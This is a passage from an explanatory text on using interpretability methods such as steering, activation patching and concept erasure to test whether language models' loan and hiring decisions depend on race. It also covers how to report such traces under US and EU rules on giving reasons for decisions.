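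Tripathy and Buckmann got even stronger results by taking μ from a late layer and adding it at layer 24. With μ from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They conclude that the late difference is a real signal that the model has learned to ignore, not accumulated noise. But μ is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, so multiplying each by ten makes a much bigger change with the late vector, and a fair comparison would need vectors of equal length.

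Two other models also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Steering mostly changed decisions on applications with Black-associated names and worked best in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5 at the layers where steering had an effect, so the edit was damaging the model's ability to answer at all.

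### What the steering supports

Changing a White-associated name to a Black-associated one moves the residual stream by μ on average, which is a strength of 1. The weakest edit in the experiment was five times as large. Since μ is about 1% of the size of the stream at layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the stream. The result shows that the signal can change decisions when someone enlarges it this much, but not that it changed any decision on an unedited application. The nearly equal approval rates suggest that it rarely did.

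The toy approver produces the same pattern. Suppose its name feature, n, is 0.1 higher on average for one group than for the other, so that μ is a change of 0.1 in n. Adding 25μ to the approved applicant raises n from 0.5 to 3, and the margin falls from +1 to −3. Subtracting 25μ from the denied applicant lowers n from 0.5 to −2, but her margin stays at −3 because there was no name penalty to remove. Steering changes the margin only when μ is added, even though names have no effect on the margin of any applicant within the natural range.

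Counting reversed decisions could create an apparent asymmetry too. If an edit moved every margin by the same 3 points, it would reverse approvals at +2 but not denials at −5. Reporting the change in margin would show whether this is happening.

It's also unclear how much the direction of μ matters, because a large push in many directions might disrupt the model enough to produce denials. The placebo vectors, from pairs of names within one group, reversed far fewer decisions, but they are also shorter, so the same multiple gives a weaker push. A stricter control would scale the placebo vectors to the length of μ and include random vectors of that length.

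### The missing race features

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find individual features behind the difference. They used sparse autoencoders from Google's public Gemma Scope 2 collection, each with about 16,000 features, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. For each feature, they estimated how much its activation differed between the two groups after adjusting for credit score, income and the other facts in the file. The features with the largest differences had no evident connection to race.

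They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that the dictionaries were too small to isolate it. The information could also be in the part of the stream that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. That part is often far more than 1% of the stream, so it could contain all of μ. An analyst could check this by calculating μ from the reconstruction errors alone and seeing how much of it remains.

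Even a perfect dictionary might not have helped, because the ranking was based on features' association with race rather than their influence on the decision. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also draws this distinction. A feature that differs only slightly between the groups but strongly affects the margin would rank low on the mortgage study's list.

### Why hidden sensitivity could still matter

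Tripathy and Buckmann argue that equal approval rates are not enough to make a model safe to use. An output test covers one prompt and one version of the model, and a lender may later change both. If the model still contains information about race that can affect decisions, a change could bring it into use. In further experiments, they found that rewriting the instructions or slightly retraining the model could create a gap between the groups. They propose that regulators ask AI vendors for steering tests and tests of resistance to manipulation as well as the usual output tests.

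The experiments with instructions and retraining support this argument better than the steering does, because lenders do rewrite their instructions but would not add 40 times μ to a model by accident. A pass-or-fail steering test would also be hard to interpret, since the toy approver would fail it even though it never used a name on an ordinary application. The test might still be useful if models that are easy to steer are also easy to manipulate, a question Tripathy and Buckmann leave to future research.

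### Hiring decisions with a real gap

Gemma-3-12B does treat the groups differently when screening job candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked it and three other open models whether to interview candidates. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, also showed gaps.

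This supports Tripathy and Buckmann's warning about relying on a single prompt. It also shows how poorly steering can predict the direction of a bias. In the mortgage test, steering Gemma-3-12B towards Black-associated names led to denials, whereas in the hiring test the model favoured Black candidates. The tasks are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but an analyst who used the mortgage result to predict the hiring result would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

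Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models. They calculated one direction for race and one for gender from a separate set of synthetic applications. For each direction u, scaled to length 1, the edit at every layer and token was

new h = h − (u · h − b) × u

where h is the residual stream and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. If one group averages 4 along the race direction and the other averages 2, every application gets a 3. The model then can't use that direction to tell the groups apart, but the value stays close to ones that real applications produce. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5.

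The edit resembles a removal test, and this time there was a natural contrast to remove, so it is much better evidence than the mortgage steering that a model was using the information. The race direction came from names and explicit statements of race, but the edit also reduced a bias in favour of candidates who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college. This suggests that the direction represents more than names.

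However, editing every layer and token doesn't show where in the model the information affected the decision, and it can have side effects. In the realistic setting, the edit raised Gemma-3-12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one of two equally sized groups to the other's level increases the average by only half the gap between them, so a 13.5-point rise suggests the edit changed other things too. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell by 3.7 points.

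In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks also used gradients to estimate how much each dictionary feature affected the yes-or-no margin. Models with more race- or gender-related features among the highest-scoring ones tended to be more biased in the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks draw no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to do the analysis. Still, they found features related to race and gender and ranked them by estimated effect on the decision, which the mortgage study didn't do.

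### Copying race information between real applications

An edit can also use only values from real applications. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models making admissions and hiring decisions. One, Gemma 2B Instruct, admitted 26% more White applicants than Black applicants. The researchers searched for a group of directions that represents race, so that copying one applicant's values along those directions into another application would have the same effect as copying the name. In 74% to 85% of test cases, this edit led to the same decision as actually swapping the names.

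Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with an average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%. This is an interchange at natural strength, so it is better evidence about ordinary decisions than steering at 40 times μ. But the group contained 500 of the residual stream's 2,048 directions, so it may have carried other information about the applicant. The researchers also found the directions with an optimiser, which can select ones that affect the decision through a path the model doesn't normally use. Changing the prompt format sometimes made the edit fail, so race directions found with one lender's application form may not work on another's.

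### Tracing a model that approves other models' answers

Several recent studies apply similar edits to models that judge answers. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two open models that rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert a single error, such as a wrong name or date, into each summary. They then copied activations from the run on the correct summary into the run on the faulty one, and measured how far the rating returned to its original value.

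Early MLPs registered the error where it occurred. Attention, mostly in layers 13 to 15, carried the information to the final token, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. Projecting the residual stream onto the rating tokens at each layer suggested that the rating settled at layer 26 of 32 in one judge and layer 25 in the other. The ordinary model used to train the first judge had a similar route, but its rating settled two layers later, so most of the process existed before the judge training.

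Vasava and Jiang traced only the pairs in which the error changed the rating, much as an analyst might trace only the 22 mortgage pairs. They point out that this excludes errors the judge missed. Their trace identifies layers and attention heads but not labeled features.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used better controls for steering than the mortgage study. They found that judge models, including Gemma-3-12B, gave the same answer a lower score when a note claimed that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Steering along the direction associated with such a cue lowered the scores of ordinary answers, and steering the other way restored the scores of answers with the cue. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. Directions from other types of cue had roughly half the effect, so much of it was specific to the cue. Even with these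 controls, Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change the score, not that the judge normally uses it.

Researchers have traced a bias to dictionary features in reward models, which give answers a numerical score that developers use to train other models. In *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with headings and bold text and the other plain. They picked ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted version, set them to zero, and tested six reward models on choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had the nicer formatting, and fell by 5.1 points when the right answer had it. One would expect both changes if the features carried a preference for formatting.

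Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers, a vector much like μ, and overall accuracy dropped to near chance. Dictionary features worked better here, unlike in the mortgage study. Formatting is an easier target than race, though, because it has its own symbols in the text. The dictionary edit also replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which by itself changed the reward scores. Setting ten random features to zero in the same way would show how much of the result came from the chosen ones.

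Another option is to edit only the last step, where a reward model multiplies its internal vector by a set of weights to get the score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changed those weights to reduce the influence of attributes such as length and confidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests. It is easy to calculate exactly how such an edit changes each score, but the edit doesn't explain how the model came to represent an answer as confident.

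### How to trace one of the 22 mortgage decisions

This proposed analysis uses one pair from the mortgage study, with invented numbers. Suppose an application has a margin of +0.3 with a White-associated name and −0.2 with a Black-associated one. The version with the Black-associated name is denied, so it is the case to explain, and the other version is the comparison case. The natural contrast is the difference between their margins, 0.5.

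If the reversal is reproducible, the name swap shows that the name affected this decision. The trace still has to show how, and whether the name's racial association played a part.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran the model in BFloat16, a number format in which a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125, and their rule counts a tie as a denial. The analyst should therefore rerun both applications at higher precision, since a reversal that disappears there came from rounding. The analyst should also rerun them with the letters for approval and denial swapped. If the reversal disappears after the swap, it depends on the answer format.

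One test is to run the application with all 30 names. If the margin is positive with all 15 White-associated names and negative with all 15 Black-associated names, something that separates the two lists decided the outcome. If the outcome varies within each list, the application is probably so close to the threshold that many small changes would reverse it. The nearly even split of the 22 pairs, 12 against 10, makes this quite likely. Swapping names within each group across all 1,500 applications would give a baseline. If that also changed about 22 decisions, the original 22 would be no evidence of a racial effect.

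The analyst should choose two names with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run matches a position in the other. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's tokens from one run to the other before the first layer should transfer the full 0.5. Repeating this at later layers and other tokens shows where the information goes. The name comes before the financial details in these applications, so it can affect how the model processes each of them. If copying the stream at the credit score's tokens transfers most of the 0.5, the name probably changed how the model read the credit score.

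Scoring can start with individual neurons and attention heads, since the dictionaries found nothing related to race. Dictionary features can be added because they have labels, with the reconstruction error scored as a separate unit. Integrated gradients with ten points between the two runs should give scores that add up to about 0.5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes failures of gradient scores that need less compute and proposes a correction.

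Suppose 40 units account for most of the score. The analyst can test them at natural values by copying their values from one run into the other. Copying from the approved run into the denied run raises the margin from −0.2 to +0.2, an installation fraction of 0.8. The reverse copy lowers the margin from +0.3 to −0.05, a removal fraction of 0.7. Random sets of 40 units from the same layers should move the margin much less. The analyst should also copy the value along μ, which is the natural-strength version of the steering experiment. If that moves the margin by only 0.02, μ had little to do with this decision, even if steering along it works well at 40 times the strength.

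Units chosen to explain the reversal in one pair of applications may fit only that pair. The analyst should test the same 40 units on the other 21 pairs, and on pairs with similar margins in which the name made no difference.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The two lists of names give opposite decisions, and the same units carry the difference in both directions | Evidence that a property separating the lists, possibly race, affected this decision through those units |
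| The decision varies among names within each list | The particular name mattered, but there is little evidence that its racial association did |
| Copying the whole stream transfers the contrast, but copying the chosen units does not | The name mattered, but the trace has missed how |
| The reconstruction error carries most of the contrast | The name mattered by a route the dictionary cannot describe |
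| The reversal disappears at higher precision | The original result is not evidence that the name mattered |

The Black-associated name got the approval in 10 of the 22 pairs, so the analyst should trace at least one of those and at least one where the White-associated name got it. If the same units favour the White-associated name in one file and the Black-associated name in another, their effect depends on the rest of the application, and an average over the pairs would hide this.

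## Reporting a trace and giving reasons for a decision

An analyst who has traced one of the 22 reversed mortgage decisions still has to explain the result to a regulator, who needs enough detail to check the work, and to the applicant, who wants to know why the lender turned her down.

### What the report should contain

Every share in a trace depends on the output measure and the comparison case, so the report should start with both, along with the natural contrast. It should identify the exact model and number format, since rounding can reverse a close decision, and the exact dictionary, since a retrained one may lack some of the features. It should also give the scoring method, the share of influence left in error terms, and the test results with 95% intervals. The analyst should list the alternatives tried, especially any that gave a different answer.

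Reports of edits inside the model need the most detail. Che and Li conclude that a claim about a feature should specify how the researchers represented it, where and at which tokens they edited it, how they wrote the new value, and how they measured behaviour. As a control, they wrote existing values back into the model. If this moves the margin, the editing procedure is changing something it shouldn't. They also set a tolerance in advance and reported no result for edits that missed the requested value by more than the tolerance.

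For each important feature, the report should state the strongest claim the evidence supports: association, control, sufficiency or use. Here is a completed report for the toy approver.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision explained | Approval of an applicant with s = 2, d = 2, n = 0.5 |
| Decision measure | Margin of +1, or a 73% probability of approval |
| Comparison case | Denied applicant with s = 0, d = 0, n = 0.5 and a margin of −3 |
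| Natural contrast | 4 |
| Model and dictionary | The three-feature formula, with no dictionary |
| Share left in error terms | 0 |
| Scores | Shapley values: 2 for s, 2 for d, 0 for n |
| Tests of s (same results for d) | Installation 1.0, removal 0, rescue 1.0 |
| Removing s and d together | 1.0 |
| Tests of n | Installation 0, removal 0; steering to 3 causes a denial |
| 95% intervals | None, because the formula is exact and the report covers one applicant |
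| Alternatives tried | Ablating one feature at a time gives s and d 0 each; a denied comparison applicant with n = 3 shifts all 4 points to n |
| Strongest claim | Use for s and d, based on rescue; control for n, only outside its natural range |

We may report that either good credit or low debt alone would have been enough for this approval. Because removing s left the margin at +1, we may not claim that the applicant would have been refused the loan with bad credit.

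### The assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that test results are not enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Words such as "circuit" and "mediator" make causal claims about a model.
2. Data support a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which is why economists state theirs when they infer causes.
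3. The usual test scores don't check these assumptions. An interchange can move the margin through a path that the model does not normally use, for example.
4. Interpretability papers rarely set out their assumptions.

They conclude that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, which method supports it. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section. The researchers should test each assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.

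Their evidence for the last premise is mixed. They found no section devoted to assumptions in any of ten papers, but six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a test score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. Two people then classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, which would rarely show whether a paper had one.

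The comparison with economics also needs a qualification. Economists often work with data from events they could not control, whereas an analyst can set a feature's value and observe the result. Measuring what that edit does to that file takes few assumptions. More assumptions are necessary to get from "this edit changed the margin" to "this is how the model reached its decision". Lin and Liu list three for activation patching, which a loan report could handle like this:

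| Assumption | Possible test | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| The traced units include every important route to the decision | Remove all of them and see how much of the contrast remains | The report has to allow for other routes |
| The edit does not open an unused path | Copy the whole component as well as the chosen direction | The edit shows control, not use |
| The margin captures the decision of interest | Compare the one-word answers with full letters on the same files | The trace explains only the one-word answer |

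Lin and Liu respond to three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that researchers who hold this view can describe their results without causal language and avoid the requirement. A lender can hardly do that, because explaining a denial involves saying what led to it. The second is that formal rules are premature, and they reply that researchers may use any causal framework they like. The third is that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. They accept this, and want reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions from token ones. This risk seems the most serious, because "We assume there is no other route" is of little use to a reader unless the analyst has looked for one.

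### How far a finding extends to other cases

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more concerned with findings that fail on new inputs. They start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three kinds of question. For a loan model, these might be:

- **Association:** Does the model deny more of the files on which this feature is active?
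- **Intervention:** Does changing the feature change the denial rate across a set of files?
- **Counterfactual:** Would changing the feature have changed the decision on this applicant's file?

Their first premise is that evidence for a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, a feature may predict denials only because it and the decision both respond to debt. They add that even the right kind of evidence can fit several explanations, as when two different circuits each produce the approval.

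Explanations that agree on every tested file can still disagree on a new one, as the toy approver and its replacement M′ = 2s − 3 did. A finding therefore extends to new cases only as far as the evidence has ruled out explanations that would give different results on them. Joshi and colleagues point to edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and to classifiers that are trained on activations and fail on new kinds of data.

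Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of 53.5% could imply more than the method had shown. This figure is uncertain because language models did the labelling, and when seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The researchers accept that verbs such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field, so the survey doesn't show that half the findings are wrong. But the wording matters more in a lender's report, because its readers may not know the convention. A report can use "predicts" for an association and "changes" for an intervention, but "the circuit" suggests that the analyst has ruled out all other circuits.

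Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, favour a more pragmatic standard, judging a method by its results on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is weak evidence about the real goal unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail at the goal. For a lender, the two positions lead to similar work, because testing the trace on new application forms and new groups of applicants is a practical way to rule out such explanations.

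An analyst can rerun a fixed model on an applicant's file with one value changed, and there is no uncertainty about the result. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless say that counterfactual claims about a single applicant remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, although their own checklist counts interchange as counterfactual evidence.

The uncertainty is about what else would have been different. If the approved applicant had bad credit, the toy approver would still approve her if her debt were low but not if it were high. The analyst therefore has to state in the report what they held fixed.

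### What US lenders have to tell applicants

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a fixed number of reasons but discourages giving more than four. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, a requirement the CFPB (2023) repeated in a circular about its sample forms. Listing the key factors behind an applicant's credit score does not satisfy the requirement to explain the denial itself.

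The CFPB has since withdrawn some of its guidance on AI. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular on giving reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB has also archived the 2023 circular. The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. The withdrawals did not repeal Regulation B, so a lender that uses a complex model still has to give specific reasons.

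### What EU law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too weak. The assessment firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

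The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would presumably fail for the same reason.

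The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A lender can learn this by editing the application, without tracing any internal features.

The Court also rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A lender might therefore have to show a regulator its full technical report while sending the applicant a short explanation.

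Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when the decision is not fully automated. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the organisation using the system must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

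It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the parts of the Act that a July 2026 amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not postpone Article 86. But Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that applicants have no claim under Article 86 before then, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list and is already in force.

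### Tying a feature to a fact in the file

The US and EU rules differ in scope, but an applicant needs reasons she can check against her own file. "Your application activated the model's high-risk feature" is no more useful to her than "your score was too low". The analyst has to find out which facts activated the feature and whether those facts affected the decision through that feature.

An attribution graph can suggest which facts in the file affected the decision, and reruns can test those suggestions. The analyst changes one fact and records the new margin, then repeats the change with the feature held at its original value. The difference between the two margins shows how much of the effect passed through the feature.

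In the toy approver, changing the denied applicant's credit from bad to good raises s from 0 to 2 and the margin from −3 to +1. If s is held at 0, the margin stays at −3, so the whole effect passes through s. In a real model, the same change might raise the margin by 2 points, but by only 0.5 with the feature held at its original value. The feature would then carry 1.5 of the 2 points, and the other 0.5 would pass through other parts of the model.

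One feature may respond to several facts. If the "high risk" feature responds to both missed payments and the applicant's neighbourhood, a letter that mentions only missed payments could leave out a principal reason, and possibly an unlawful one. The analyst should change each fact separately and then together.

Analysts can give different reasons for the same decision even when those reasons name parts of the input. Mahale also generated statements of the kind Article 86 might require, which put the relevant part of the input first. In the simplest version, which had only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs of analyses still produced different ones.

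### When changing the file is better than tracing

If an applicant asks whether she would have got the loan with less debt, the direct test is to lower the debt in her file and rerun the model. The result reflects every route through the network, including attention and anything a dictionary has missed. The test takes one run if the model always gives the same answer to the same file, or repeated runs if the answers vary. A lender can do this even with a commercial model whose internal values it can't see. Changing the file is also the better way to test whether a name affects decisions, and is how Tripathy and Buckmann found the 22 reversals.

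The toy approver's denied applicant has bad credit and high debt. Changing either fact alone raises the margin to +1, so the lender could give both as reasons and add that improving either would have been enough. The stricter model, which requires good credit and low debt together, would still deny the applicant after either change, but changing both raises its margin to +1. An analyst who changed one fact at a time would find no reason for the stricter model's denial. Testing every pair of facts in a file of ten takes 45 runs.

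The size of each change also matters. A large enough income might reverse almost any denial, but that doesn't make low income a principal reason. Values typical of approved applicants give a more useful comparison. If the analyst has to change other facts to keep the edited file believable, the report should list those changes too.

Input tests can't always identify the factors the lender considered. In the earlier example, the bank checks credit scores only for men, but input tests could lead to a denial letter citing Alice's credit. Finding out that the bank never checked her credit requires evidence about its internal steps.

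A trace is also useful when the analyst doesn't know which fact to change. A long application may contain an employer's name or a phrase in a personal statement that nobody thought to test. If the trace points to the employer, the analyst can replace the name with several others and rerun the model. If the decision stays the same, the analyst should change the employer together with the other likely reasons before leaving the employer out of the letter.
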